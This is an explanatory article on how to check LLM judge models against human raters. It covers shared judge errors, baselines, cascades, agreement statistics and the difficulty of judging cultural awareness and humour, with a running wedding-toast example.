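Careless human labels or shared severity could produce this pattern, so Rao and Callison-Burch looked at individual errors. They took the 12 errors Jev was most confident about from each graded data set, 84 in all, and checked the three language models' verdicts on the same pairs. Of those 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) matched Jev's wrong answer.

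They estimated how much repetition to expect anyway by calculating how often each language model gave that same wrong answer on other responses with the same criterion and human label. This accounts for shared severity, because a harsh judge gives low levels to those other responses too. The expected figure was 50%. The language models repeated 87% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with an expected 48%.

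Some of these errors may not be errors. Of the 72 errors for which several people's ratings were available, 62 were on pairs where those people disagreed. But disagreement can't account for the result on HealthBench, one of the yes/no data sets, where physicians were unanimous on 11 of the 12 confident errors examined. The language models still repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with 10 expected.

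One possible cause is that human raters apply conventions that the rubric leaves out. The grammar levels for the learners' essays differ mainly in words such as "many", "some" and "minimal". Trained raters had learned what counts as "some" errors for a learner in grades 8 to 12, but the judges had only the rubric's text. The judges' scores were closer to the human raters' on cohesion, where the levels describe features a reader can find in the essay, such as transitional words.

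In another example, people and judges rated two sets of chatbot replies using the same wording for the "engaging" criterion. The judges scored replies 0.7 to 1.0 levels lower than people did on one set and at most 0.3 lower on the other. The human raters had apparently judged each reply against others in its set. In a third case, people said that replies used a supplied fact well even when the prompt contained no fact. The judges that said no were arguably following the criterion better than the human raters.

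Rao and Callison-Burch arrived at this explanation after inspecting the errors, and they haven't tested it by giving judges scored examples. The Decider is also an exception. It saw the same text about the learners' essays as the other judges, and with one way of reading its levels, it matched people 51.0% of the time, close to the 51.4% agreement between the two raters. Still, adding a sample toast for each level of humour would be easy to try.

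### Baselines that never read the response

On two of the data sets, a baseline that ignored the response's text did about as well as most judges, or better. On HelpSteer2, the baseline gave every response the most common human level for each criterion and was right 60.0% of the time. Jev and the three language models were right between 39% and 55% of the time. The Decider was right 63.1% of the time, which was not significantly better than the baseline.

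For LFQA, the baseline's only input was whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer. It was right 68.1% of the time, compared with 65% to 72% for the judges, and none of the judges differed significantly from it.

The baselines had a small advantage because Rao and Callison-Burch set them using the same labels the baselines had to predict. They are also useless for most practical purposes, because a baseline that gives every reply the same level can't be used to tell which reply is better, and its weighted kappa is zero. On LFQA, the judges' weighted kappas were 0.43 to 0.51, compared with 0.28 for the baseline, so the judges seemed to detect differences in quality. But the baseline is still needed to interpret an exact accuracy of 55% on HelpSteer2, since giving every reply the same level gets 60%.

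### Panels of judges and stronger fallbacks

The usual argument for a panel of judges assumes independent errors. If three judges are each right 70% of the time on a yes/no criterion, the majority is right with probability

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784.$$

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and always make the same mistakes, their majority vote is also right only 70% of the time, so the developer pays three times as much as for one judge without improving accuracy.

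In Rao and Callison-Burch's data, the median verdict of the three language models did not beat the best single judge among Jev and those models on any of the nine data sets. On the learners' essays, the median was 12.8 points less accurate than the best single judge. It also matched Jev's answer on 82 of the 84 confident errors.

Shared errors also limit a cascade, in which a cheap judge keeps the verdicts it is confident about and passes the rest to a stronger judge. On the cases it passes on, the cascade is exactly as accurate as the stronger judge. The gain over using the stronger judge for everything is therefore

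$$\text{gain} = k\,(a_{\text{cheap}} - a_{\text{strong}}),$$

where $k$ is the share of cases that the cheap judge keeps and the two accuracies are for those cases only. On HealthBench, Jev kept 67% of the cases and was right on 86.3% of them, while Gemini was right on 83.3% of the same cases. The gain was 2.0 points. No other cascade with Jev first and the standard settings gained more over the best single judge, even though Rao and Callison-Burch chose the confidence threshold on the data they tested.

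Using more expensive language models as fallbacks raised accuracy by at most 1.7 points over the best single judge in either price range, but these models weren't reliably more accurate than cheaper ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, was right less often than the cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash. The comparison didn't include OpenAI's top model of that generation, GPT-5.6 Sol, so a much better fallback might still help.

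On seven of the nine data sets, a cascade that roughly matched the best language-model judge cost less than half as much.

Sending uncertain cases to a person avoids the risk of a second model making the same mistake, but only for the cases that are sent. If the judge wrongly gives a dry, very funny toast a 2 with high confidence, no person will see it. A person should therefore check a random sample of the confident verdicts as well as the uncertain ones.

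### RubricEval: testing verdicts on single criteria

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, tested judges on 3,486 yes/no verdicts about whether a response followed one requirement of its instructions. The criteria came from existing benchmarks, where people had written or checked them. Nine open models wrote the responses, so the failures arose naturally. Labelling everything by hand would have been slow, so models produced the labels in three steps:

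1. Four models from different companies (Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1) judged each response on its whole list of criteria. Pan and colleagues discarded every criterion on which all four agreed.
2. The same four models judged each remaining criterion separately and gave reasons. If they now agreed, the case went into the easy subset, which has 2,034 cases.
3. For the rest, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four models' reasons and gave their own verdicts. If both agreed, the case went into the hard subset, which has 1,452 cases. Otherwise Pan and colleagues discarded it.

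Two people then labelled a random sample of 160 cases and agreed with the models' labels 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70. A judge that always agreed with these people would score only about 85% against the models' labels, so small differences between the top judges mean little.

Four judges took both subsets. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, where guessing scores 50.

| Judge | Easy | Hard |
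|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9 | 63.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6 | 75.9 |
| o3-mini | 87.2 | 70.2 |
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 56.0 |

On the hard subset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7, GPT-4.1 63.1, GPT-5.1 72.3, Gemini 3 Pro 83.0 and o3 84.8. All of these models now have successors. The ranking also isn't entirely fair, because some of the judges were used to build the test. A case entered the hard subset only if o3 agreed with its label, which favours o3. The selection works against GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were among the four original models, because the subset contains only cases on which those four disagreed, so at least one of them was wrong on each case.

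Pan and colleagues also compared separate calls with one call for the whole list. When the judges gave reasons, separate calls raised balanced accuracy from 69.9 to 77.4 for Qwen2.5-32B and from 70.4 to 82.2 for GPT-4.1. But in PRIMEAPE, separate calls with reasons slightly lowered agreement with people.

The way Pan and colleagues built the benchmark probably explains part of this difference. They removed the cases on which whole-list judging was unanimous, then labelled the easy subset by judging each criterion separately with reasons. When GPT-4.1 judges the criteria of an easy case separately, it nearly repeats the step that produced the label, and it scored 95.7 on that subset. The gain was smaller on the hard subset, about 4 points for GPT-4.1 and 5 for Qwen.

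Separate calls also brought different judges' scores closer together. When three judges marked the same model's responses in one call without reasons, the pass rate ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. With separate calls and reasons, the range narrowed to between 62% and 74%. A 12-point gap caused only by the choice of judge would still exceed many differences between models.

Pan and colleagues identify five types of criterion on which most judges were relatively inaccurate: staying on topic, following a format, meeting general standards of quality, completing the task and keeping a persona. The judges were still right at least half the time on each type. On persona criteria, such as sounding like a painfully shy 11-year-old girl, accuracy was between 71% and 82%. Three of the four judges were 4 to 6 points less accurate on these criteria than on average, and GPT-4o was slightly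 more accurate.

A program can check many formats more reliably than a judge can. Personas are harder to check because people may disagree about what fits a persona. Instead of requiring a toast to sound like a close colleague of Kwame's, a rubric could require that the speaker describe working with him and not claim to have known him as a child.

### High agreement with a kappa of zero

Suppose people check 100 toasts for jokes that rely on stereotypes about Ghanaians, and pass 95 of them. A judge passes all 100. The two agree on 95 toasts, so the observed agreement is 0.95. By chance they would agree with probability

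$$p_e = 0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0 = 0.95,$$

so kappa is (0.95 − 0.95)/(1 − 0.95) = 0. The judge has caught none of the five offensive toasts.

A second judge passes 93 of the 95 acceptable toasts and rejects three of the five offensive ones. Its agreement is 0.96, only 0.01 higher than the first judge's, but its kappa is 0.58.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) instead leaves out kappa because it can be very low on such lopsided data even when agreement is high. It reports raw agreement with two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. With two verdicts, PABAK is twice the agreement minus one. The judge that passes everything would get a PABAK of 0.90 and an AC1 of 0.95, so neither measure would show that it never catches an offensive toast. It is safer to report how many of the passes and how many of the failures the judge got right, alongside whichever summary measure seems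 useful.

Studies often report agreement with experts without reporting how often the experts gave the most common answer. For example, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reports agreement ranging from 0.66 to 0.96 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.83. Readers need that frequency to judge whether 0.83 is good.

A gap between agreement and kappa can also have other causes. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found that agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an agreement of 0.85 and a kappa of 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but also say that the three possible answers (first response, second response and tie) were balanced. Chance agreement would then be about one third, and an agreement of 0.85 would give a kappa of about 0.77. Much of the gap probably comes from ties, because the agreement figures leave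 out pairs that people had called a tie, while the kappa figures apparently include them.

Their results give a good reason to check a judge on the task it will be used for. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which uses human preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench, where the better response is the objectively correct one.

### Checking a judge on each criterion

The following procedure combines the checks in these studies. Developers should go through it separately for each criterion.

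1. **Collect human ratings.** Several people rate the same responses independently, using the wording that the judge will see. In *MedConsultBench* (2026), for example, two board-certified clinicians rate every response in the check. The sample should include enough responses at every level. If only five toasts contain a stereotype, a judge that catches three of them could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

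2. **Measure how well the people agree.** *SCICONVBENCH* (2026) compared two judges with people on 80 cases, and the judges did worst on the measures where the human raters had disagreed most. If people can't agree on a toast's humour, the criterion may need clearer levels. If they still disagree after that, an average of several people's ratings is a better target than any one person's.

3. **Score a trivial baseline.** The simplest one gives every response the most common level. Another could use only the response's length or the name of the model that wrote it. A judge that can't beat these on the measure that matters isn't worth paying for.

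4. **Compare the judge with the people.** For yes/no criteria, this means counting errors among both the passes and the failures. For graded criteria, it means reporting exact agreement, weighted kappa and rank correlation. *Judge's Verdict* checks correlation before it compares kappas, which prevents a high correlation from hiding wrong levels.

5. **Measure and correct the offset.** The offset is the judge's average score minus the people's. It is worth calculating for weak and strong responses separately, in case the judge squeezes the scale. In the essay audit, 30 to 100 human-scored essays were enough to correct a constant offset. The developer should then test the correction on responses that played no part in it.

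6. **Rescore a fixed set after every change.** The developer keeps some of the human-rated responses and has the judge score them again whenever the model, the prompt or the rubric changes. Comparing the old and new scores response by response removes differences in quality between the responses. In the audit, 20 essays were enough to detect each of the four larger version shifts at least 86% of the time, while the smallest, 19 points out of 1,000, took about 100. For humour scored from 1 to 5, suppose the change in a toast's score varies with a standard deviation of 0.8 levels. Twenty toasts would then reveal an average shift of half a level about three times in four, and a shift of a quarter of a level would need about 80. After any shift large enough to matter, the developer should calibrate the judge again before comparing new scores with old ones.

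## Judging cultural awareness

Checking a judge model against people is especially hard for cultural awareness, because the people have to know the cultural setting and may still disagree about it. A judge can also do well on one part of the criterion and badly on another, so each part needs its own check.

### Five parts of the criterion

| Part | A fault in the toast for Kwame and Esi | What could settle it |
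|---|---|---|
| Facts about customs | Gives the wrong meaning for Esi's name | A reference work |
| Fit with local norms | Teases the groom before greeting the elders | Someone who knows what these families expect |
| Register and dialect | Ends with a correctly worded proverb that sounds pompous | A dictionary for the wording, a fluent speaker for the tone |
| Avoidance of stereotypes | Jokes that Ghanaians are always late | A written list for familiar stereotypes, a local reader for subtler ones |
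| Variation within a culture | Treats one group's custom as the custom of all Ghanaians | A reference work for broad differences, the families for their own habits |

Even which facts are correct can depend on the family. Akan, which includes Twi and Fante, is the first language of about 44% of Ghanaians, according to *A Systematic Review of NLP for Ghanaian Languages* (2024). Ga, Ewe and several other languages are also widely spoken. Esi is a Fante name, and a family that speaks Asante Twi usually uses Akosua instead. A reference work helps only if the judge knows which group the guests belong to.

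### What judges miss in JuICE

*JuICE* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests how well judges find cultural and linguistic errors in long answers. The benchmark covers the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, with answers in English for all four countries and also in Korean, Indonesian and Bengali. Three models wrote 1,050 answers to everyday requests for stories, creative ideas and advice. Another model then corrected the grammar so that simple slips wouldn't crowd out the other errors.

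For each answer, two native speakers from a group of 44 independently marked the phrases they thought were wrong and explained why. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did the same. Each speaker then reviewed the other's marks, and both reviewed the models' marks. The data set contains only the 7,470 errors that every reviewer accepted.

The researchers call an error thin if it is on the surface or easy to verify, such as naming a degree that a university doesn't offer. Thick errors take more interpretation. For example, one story described the scent of jasmine as a sign of peace, but in Indonesia, especially on Java, a sudden smell of jasmine suggests spirits and death.

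They then asked ten judges to mark the errors in each answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest F1, at 0.51. It found 55% of the errors, and 46% of its marks matched an error in the data set. GPT-5.5 was close behind at 0.50. Claude Opus 4.7's marks matched an error more often (55%), but it found only 36% of the errors. All three models now have successors. The table shows how the six best judges did on five kinds of error.

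| Kind of error | Share found |
|---|---|
| Surface language mistakes | 36–72% |
| False facts about a culture | 38–69% |
| Wrong symbolic or emotional meaning | 25–55% |
| Overgeneralising, or confusing one group with another | 28–47% |
| Essential cultural context left out | 19–31% |

Missing context is probably the hardest error to catch because the judge has to notice something that isn't in the text. These figures are approximate because a model sorted the errors into categories, and it agreed moderately with people on a sample (a kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.59 between people).

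The judges may raise fewer false alarms than the figures indicate. When people reviewed the errors that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had marked for the data set, they accepted 84% to 93% of them, depending on the setting and the model. A newer Gemini model seems unlikely to be right less than half the time. Some of its unmatched marks are probably real errors that nobody had recorded, although reviewers may accept plausible explanations too easily.

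The evidence that judges miss errors is stronger. No judge caught more than 48% of the errors that people had found. Models built for Korea or Southeast Asia did no better than the best general models, even on answers in their own languages. In a simpler test, the judges only had to say whether a sentence contained an error. Claude Opus 4.7 classified 85% of the sentences correctly, but most sentences had no error, and it recognised only 24% of the faulty ones.

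### Criteria written by Egyptian and Iraqi experts

Judges might do better if someone who knows the culture tells them what to look for. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, tested judges with rubrics written by native speakers of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic. The 103 rubrics, from July 2026, each cover one prompt, 53 about culture and 50 about language.

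The experts first tried each prompt on a model to check that it was difficult, and discarded the output. They then wrote the criteria for a correct answer before seeing any of the responses they would grade. After reading a response, an expert added a penalty for each error in it. Each criterion is either explicit, stating what to look for, or implicit, relying on a native speaker's sense of what is right.

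One prompt asks what Iraqis call the 25,000-dinar and 10,000-dinar banknotes. The nicknames come from the notes' colours, red and green. The rubric gives 10 points for the right nickname for the larger note, an explicit criterion, and 4 points for authentic Iraqi dialect and natural phrasing, an implicit one. Meta's model Muse Spark met none of the five positive criteria and made six errors, such as calling the 25,000-dinar note by a nickname for 250 dinars. It scored −26 out of 37, or −70%.

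Five judges then graded 302 responses from three models, but no judge graded responses from its own provider's model. The table shows the average distance between each judge's score and the expert's, in percentage points, and whether the judge scored higher or lower overall.

| Judge | Distance, culture | Distance, language | Average score minus expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2 | 8.2 | −1.1 |
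| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.0 | 9.2 | +3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.6 | 10.0 | +6.1 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 13.3 | 11.5 | +6.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 15.4 | 10.6 | +2.0 |

Every judge was further from the experts on culture than on language. Abdoli and colleagues attribute this to implicit criteria. Their explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the two kinds of prompt and left a direct comparison of explicit and implicit criteria to later work. Only one of the 11 criteria in the banknote rubric is implicit. Experts may also disagree with each other more about culture than about language, but the study couldn't measure this because only one expert graded each response.

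The penalties also made the judges' task easier than it would be in practice. An expert added a penalty only after finding the error, so a judge could get every penalty right by always answering that the error was present. A judge could go wrong only by overlooking or excusing a listed error, which raises the score. This may partly explain why four of the five judges were lenient. A developer grading a new response has no list of its errors, so the JuICE results are a better guide in that situation.

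Model judges can also be stricter than local people. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), native speakers of ten African languages scored answers from a language tutor and mostly gave higher scores than GPT-5.2 did, including on linguistic and cultural accuracy. The differences were larger for some languages, such as Yoruba and Zulu, so a correction for severity measured in one language may not suit another. Many developers don't measure these differences at all. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists studies that never compared their judge with people, and describes one that did and found significantly lower agreement for Bengali and Odia.

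### Two studies where judges did well

Vo and Koyejo (2026), in *CURE*, had models decide whether behaviour was acceptable in a particular culture and explain why. GPT-5 judged the explanations on four qualities, each with its own set of scenarios:

- coverage, or whether the explanation includes every essential part of the relevant norm
- specificity, or whether it reflects the norm of a subgroup, such as a religious or regional one
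- connotation, or whether it interprets a cultural symbol correctly
- coherence, or whether it connects the person, the situation and the norm

Three trained annotators rated 400 of the responses. The judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.72 to 0.81, and the annotators also agreed well with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65 to 0.79). Both kinds of agreement were highest on connotation, and the annotators agreed least on specificity.

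The judge and the annotators had 78 large disagreements. In 38%, the difficulty was a fine distinction between subgroups. In 32%, the judge missed which of the conflicting norms mattered more in that culture. In 24%, the judge mistook length for coherence. Vo and Koyejo then adjusted the coherence scores for length, and the scores' correlation with human ratings rose from 0.75 to 0.81.

*VIDEONORMS* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 15-second clips from four American and four Chinese television shows. Models had to say whether a character followed or broke a social norm, and support this with evidence from the character's words and body language. GPT-5 compared that evidence with reference evidence and scored the match from 1 to 5. Reviewers checked 100 of GPT-5's verdicts for each country and marked 5 of the American ones and 6 of the Chinese ones as wrong. However, checking a verdict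 that has already been given tends to produce higher agreement than scoring the evidence independently.

### Does a reference turn judgment into matching?

Varimalla and colleagues call the judge's task easy because it only compares evidence with a reference, so they don't expect the judge to introduce cultural bias. The easy task may also be why so few verdicts were wrong. The judge in CURE had similar help. For example, its prompt for coverage included the correct norm, so it only had to check whether the explanation contained that norm. The annotators probably relied on the supplied norms too, since three people can't know the customs of all 145 countries in the specificity scenarios alone. The high correlations therefore show that GPT-5 and people match texts in similar ways, but they provide little evidence about whether GPT-5 knows the cultures.

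*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna et al., 2026) provides a more controlled comparison. Five LLM judges and three people scored the same 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Of the three qualities scored, only task quality could be verified, because it concerned whether the answer met the task's constraints. The table gives average correlations between pairs of raters.

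| Quality | Judge and person | Two people | First as a share of second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.42 | 0.47 | 88% |
| Absence of invented content | 0.24 | 0.36 | 66% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.21 | 0.36 | 58% |

Each row used the same answers, judges and people, so they can't explain the difference. But the qualities differ in more than verifiability. Checking whether an answer meets a constraint may need little knowledge of India, while judging whether its Tamil sounds natural needs a good command of Tamil. On the two less verifiable qualities, the judges also agreed with one another about as much as people did, so a developer who looked only at agreement between judges would have missed the problem.

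JuICE tested two kinds of help, and neither worked well. Given definitions and examples of each kind of error, Gemma 4 31B found 39% of the errors instead of 34%, but the share of its marks that were right fell from 60% to 52%, so F1 barely changed. Definitions don't supply the local knowledge a judge needs, such as which jokes people in Accra would hear as stereotypes.

They also had Gemma extract the cultural claims in each answer and check them against outside sources. F1 was 0.20 with Wikipedia and 0.12 with Google Search, compared with 0.43 when the same model simply marked the errors. Wikipedia often had nothing on a claim, so the method flagged many acceptable sentences. With Google Search, it missed errors because the results supported claims that were true but misused. One answer used the Korean word *han*, which refers to a collective feeling of grief and sorrow, as if it referred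 specifically to mourning the dead. The search confirmed the definition, but Korean readers objected to how the answer used the word.

A reference therefore seems to help when it states what is right in the specific case, as the norms in CURE did. General definitions and encyclopedias leave most of the judgment to the model. None of these studies gave a judge the same criterion with and without a case-specific reference, which would be the best test. If this explanation is right, someone who knows the culture still has to make the difficult judgment when writing the reference. If that person gets a custom wrong, the judge will mark correct answers as wrong.

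Relying on references can also narrow what a rubric measures. Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, examined SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 questions that each have a single, indisputable answer. Of its 128 questions about Colombia, 117 ask when a municipality was founded, and Zahra and colleagues traced these to one contributor. A founding date is easy to verify, unlike most of what people in a town know about its past. A toast rubric made up entirely of checkable facts could similarly test the meanings of names thoroughly without assessing whether the guests would feel respected.

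### Whose standard the levels encode

On the five-level scale for cultural awareness given earlier, a toast that insults the guests gets a 1 and a toast that makes no mistakes gets at least a 3. Two Ghanaians could accept those descriptions and still disagree about whether a particular joke is an insult, so the toast's level would depend on which of them the developer asked.

Disagreement of this kind is common. In JuICE, reviewers accepted only 64% of the errors that another American had marked in the American answers, compared with 87% for Bengali answers about Bangladesh. The kinds of error may explain the difference. Most errors in the American answers were thick, such as an unfortunate connotation, while most in the Bengali answers were thin, such as a spelling mistake, and people can agree more easily about thin errors.

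In VideoNorms, all three annotators agreed on 54% of the American items but only 14% of the Chinese ones. A Gemini model had drafted the annotations, and people changed about half of the fields for the Chinese shows, compared with about a fifth for the American ones. The annotators therefore had more opportunities to differ on the Chinese items, so the lower agreement doesn't show that Chinese viewers disagree more about manners.

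Both projects then removed disputed items. JuICE dropped errors that a reviewer rejected, and VideoNorms kept only items with strong agreement. This gives cleaner labels, but the results then describe how judges do only where people agree. It also gives the raters a lot of influence. Of the 14 Bangladeshi annotators in JuICE, 93% were men and 71% were under 25, so they might not notice what would offend an older woman at a wedding.

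Experts can also differ in how strictly they grade. Abdoli and colleagues found that their Egyptian experts were more lenient, so Muse Spark's averages of −23% on the Iraqi questions about culture and +64% on the Egyptian ones may overstate how much more it knows about Egypt. The experts recorded invented facts, which leave little room for leniency, 1.7 times as often for Iraqi responses as for Egyptian ones. They recorded terms or customs attributed to the wrong place or meaning about 117 times as often, and a difference that large probably comes at least partly from the graders.

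An average hides all of this. Suppose ten Ghanaian readers score two toasts for cultural awareness.

| | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Toast F | seven 5s and three 1s | 3.8 |
| Toast G | eight 4s and two 3s | 3.8 |

Toast G is safe to give. Toast F delights most readers but insults three of them, and if those three are the only older readers, it could offend many guests at a wedding full of grandparents. A judge calibrated to the average rating would learn to give both toasts about the same score. A majority vote would be worse, because it would favour Toast F.

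The developer should therefore keep the individual scores and record relevant facts about the raters, such as their age and first language. For a wedding toast, the share of raters who give it a 1 matters more than the average, since all the guests hear the same speech. For a private reply, using the scores of raters with a similar background to the user would make more sense.

### Three criteria for the toast

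A judge model could check the following two criteria, because each contains the cultural knowledge it needs.

1. **Thanks both families before the first joke.** Suppose Esi's aunt has told the speaker that the older guests will expect this. The judge doesn't need to know anything about Ghanaian weddings, only to find the thanks and the first joke and see which comes first. The criterion also catches missing context, the kind of error that judges in JuICE found least often.

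2. **Implies that all Ghanaians speak Twi or Fante.** This criterion has a negative weight. A note for the judge adds that both belong to Akan, the first language of about 44% of Ghanaians. The judge can then catch a line such as "as you all say in Ghanaian" without having to know how many languages the country has.

The third criterion needs a Ghanaian reader.

3. **The closing proverb would sound natural and respectful to the older guests.** The reader scores this from 1 to 5, with a description of each level, and says what sounds wrong.

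A dictionary of proverbs could confirm a proverb's wording, but not whether a colleague of the groom should say it. *GhanaNLP Parallel Corpora* (2026), which describes collections of text in five Ghanaian languages, calls native speakers essential for validating dialect and notes that the Twi collection includes culturally protected proverbs. Whoever judges the response has to speak the proverb's language, so a Ga speaker who has always lived in Accra may be unable to judge one in Fante.

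It would be best to ask two readers, one from a background like each family's, and to keep their scores separate. If one gives the proverb a 5 and the other a 1, the speaker should choose a different proverb.

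## Judging humour

A toast can suit every guest and still get no laughs. The top humour level suggested earlier requires several jokes that depend on knowing the couple but doesn't require anyone to laugh, so six laboured jokes about Kwame's colour-coded lunch schedule would earn a 5.

### Four questions in one criterion

The criterion "is funny" can combine four questions: whether the speaker attempts a joke, whether the joke's mechanism works, whether people find it funny, and whether it suits the audience.

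The mechanism makes a line a joke rather than a statement. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1972 theory by Suls, in which a listener notices that something doesn't fit and then finds a rule that makes it fit. In a pun, the rule is a word's second meaning.

All four of these invented lines have a problem, but each needs a different repair.

| Line in the toast | Attempted | Works | Funny | Suits the guests |
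|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Kwame is a careful planner." | no | – | no | yes |
| "Kwame colour-codes his lunches, so Esi is a stapler." | yes | no | no | yes |
| "They are well suited, and his is even ironed." | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A story about Kwame's former girlfriends that the whole office loves | yes | yes | yes | no |

### What judges reward in Oogiri

Oogiri is a Japanese game in which players give funny answers to a prompt. One prompt asked for something to say while tearing up a coupon, and a popular answer was that a funeral director shouldn't say "See you next time!"

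Sakabe and colleagues took 200 prompts from two websites where players vote on answers. For each prompt they collected eight answers. Three came from players, one with the most votes, one with an average number and one with the fewest. One was a top-voted answer to a different prompt, and one was a deliberately serious answer by GPT-4.1. The other three were jokes by GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

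Four Japanese speakers and the three models each scored every answer from 0 to 4 on six qualities. One of these qualities, "empathy", meant how relatable the answer was. The table shows the rank correlations between each model's scores and the human scores.

| Quality | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Clarity | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
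| Relevance | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Intelligence | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Empathy | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Overall funniness | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

Every model agreed with people least on funniness. The average funniness scores suggest why.

| Answer | People | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most votes | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Average votes | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
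| Fewest votes | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Answer to a different prompt | 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Serious answer | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1's joke | 1.6 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

People found the misplaced answers the least funny, while Gemini scored them about as highly as the best answers. The models partly detected that these answers were out of place. GPT-4.1 gave them 2.6 for relevance, compared with 3.7 for the most popular answers, but its funniness scores barely fell. Such a judge might give high marks to a joke copied from a toast for another couple.

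The models did recognise serious answers, so they seem better at telling whether someone is trying to be funny than whether the attempt succeeds. Among the most popular answers, models' funniness scores barely correlated with people's (−0.04 to 0.06). The narrow range of quality among these answers doesn't fully explain the low correlations, because people's intelligence scores varied only slightly more than their funniness scores, yet models' intelligence scores correlated with people's at 0.36 to 0.41. But people may disagree more about funniness than about intelligence, which would make an average of four funniness ratings less reliable.

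Sakabe and colleagues also found that funniness tracked empathy most closely for people and novelty most closely for all three models. They conclude that models and people value different things in a joke, but the choice of answers probably accounts for part of the contrast. The misplaced answers were novel but hard to relate to, while the serious ones were easy to relate to but not novel. A model that rated the misplaced answers as funny and the serious ones as unfunny would show a link with novelty even if novelty didn't affect how it compared two real jokes.

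Romanowski, Valois and Fukui (2025) gave models transcripts of stand-up comedy routines and asked them to pick out the funny parts. Accuracy was around 50%, and telling the model to adopt a persona didn't help much. Transcripts leave out timing and delivery, so this may be harder than judging jokes written to be read.

The successors of these three judges may do better.

### How far people agree about jokes

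In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) trained a small model to write jokes about news headlines. Llama 3.3 70B chose the training jokes and was also the main judge of the results, so the findings depended heavily on its judgments of humour. Three people checked those judgments by each picking the funnier joke in 60 pairs.

All three people agreed on 31.7% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random. The judge matched the majority choice on 35 of the 60 pairs (58.3%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in eight, although Ajayi and Mitra call the result well above chance. Most pairs compared two good jokes, so people would probably agree more often on ordinary pairs.

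In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) built a leaderboard of nine joke-writing models and had three people and two judge models compare 90 pairs of jokes. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.42 among the people, 0.43 to 0.46 between Llama 3.3 70B and each person, and 0.51 between Llama and the other judge, Qwen 2.5 72B. By this measure, Llama agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another.

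However, an alpha of 0.42 means very little here. Ajayi and Mitra recorded each vote as the name of the winning model. Only two models can win a given pair, but alpha estimates chance agreement as if any of the nine could. If the nine models won equally often, two people tossing coins would disagree half the time, while the formula would expect them to disagree 8/9 of the time. Their alpha would be

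$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{0.5}{8/9} \approx 0.44.$$

The exact chance level is different because the models didn't win equally often and raters could declare a tie. Still, a value near 0.4 is not evidence that people agreed. *HumorGen* reports a similar alpha, 0.41, for the judge and the three people together. If votes had been recorded as "first joke" or "second joke", alpha would have been below 0.1.

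Across the full HumorRank tournament, the two judges chose the same winner in 83% of 25,200 comparisons. This agreement makes the leaderboard stable, but two judges can agree because they overlook the same things, as with the shared errors described earlier.

### What a perfect judge could score

Suppose that in every HumorGen pair, 65% of people would prefer one joke and 35% the other. Three people chosen at random would all agree with probability 0.65³ + 0.35³ = 0.317, which matches the observed rate of agreement. A perfect judge would always choose the joke that most people prefer. The table shows how often it would match people's choices.

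| Compared with | Perfect judge | HumorGen's judge |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 65% | 52.4% |
| Majority of 3 people | 72% | 58.3% |
| Majority of 25 people | 94% | not tested |

Two people would agree 54.5% of the time. The perfect judge does somewhat better because it has no quirks of its own, but it can't predict the quirks of the person it is compared with. These limits are rough, since some real pairs divide people more evenly than this and others less. Even so, 58.3% should be compared with roughly 72%, not 100%.

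A similar limit applies to scores. Suppose any two people's scores have correlation $r$, and the rest of each person's score is individual taste that no judge could predict. A judge's correlation with the average of $k$ people then can't exceed

$$\sqrt{\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}}.$$

If $r$ is 0.3, the limit is 0.55 for one person, 0.79 for four people and 0.95 for twenty. Even if $r$ were only 0.1, the limit for four people would be about 0.55. The Oogiri judges' correlations of 0.17 to 0.27 are well below that, so human disagreement probably isn't the only reason they are low.

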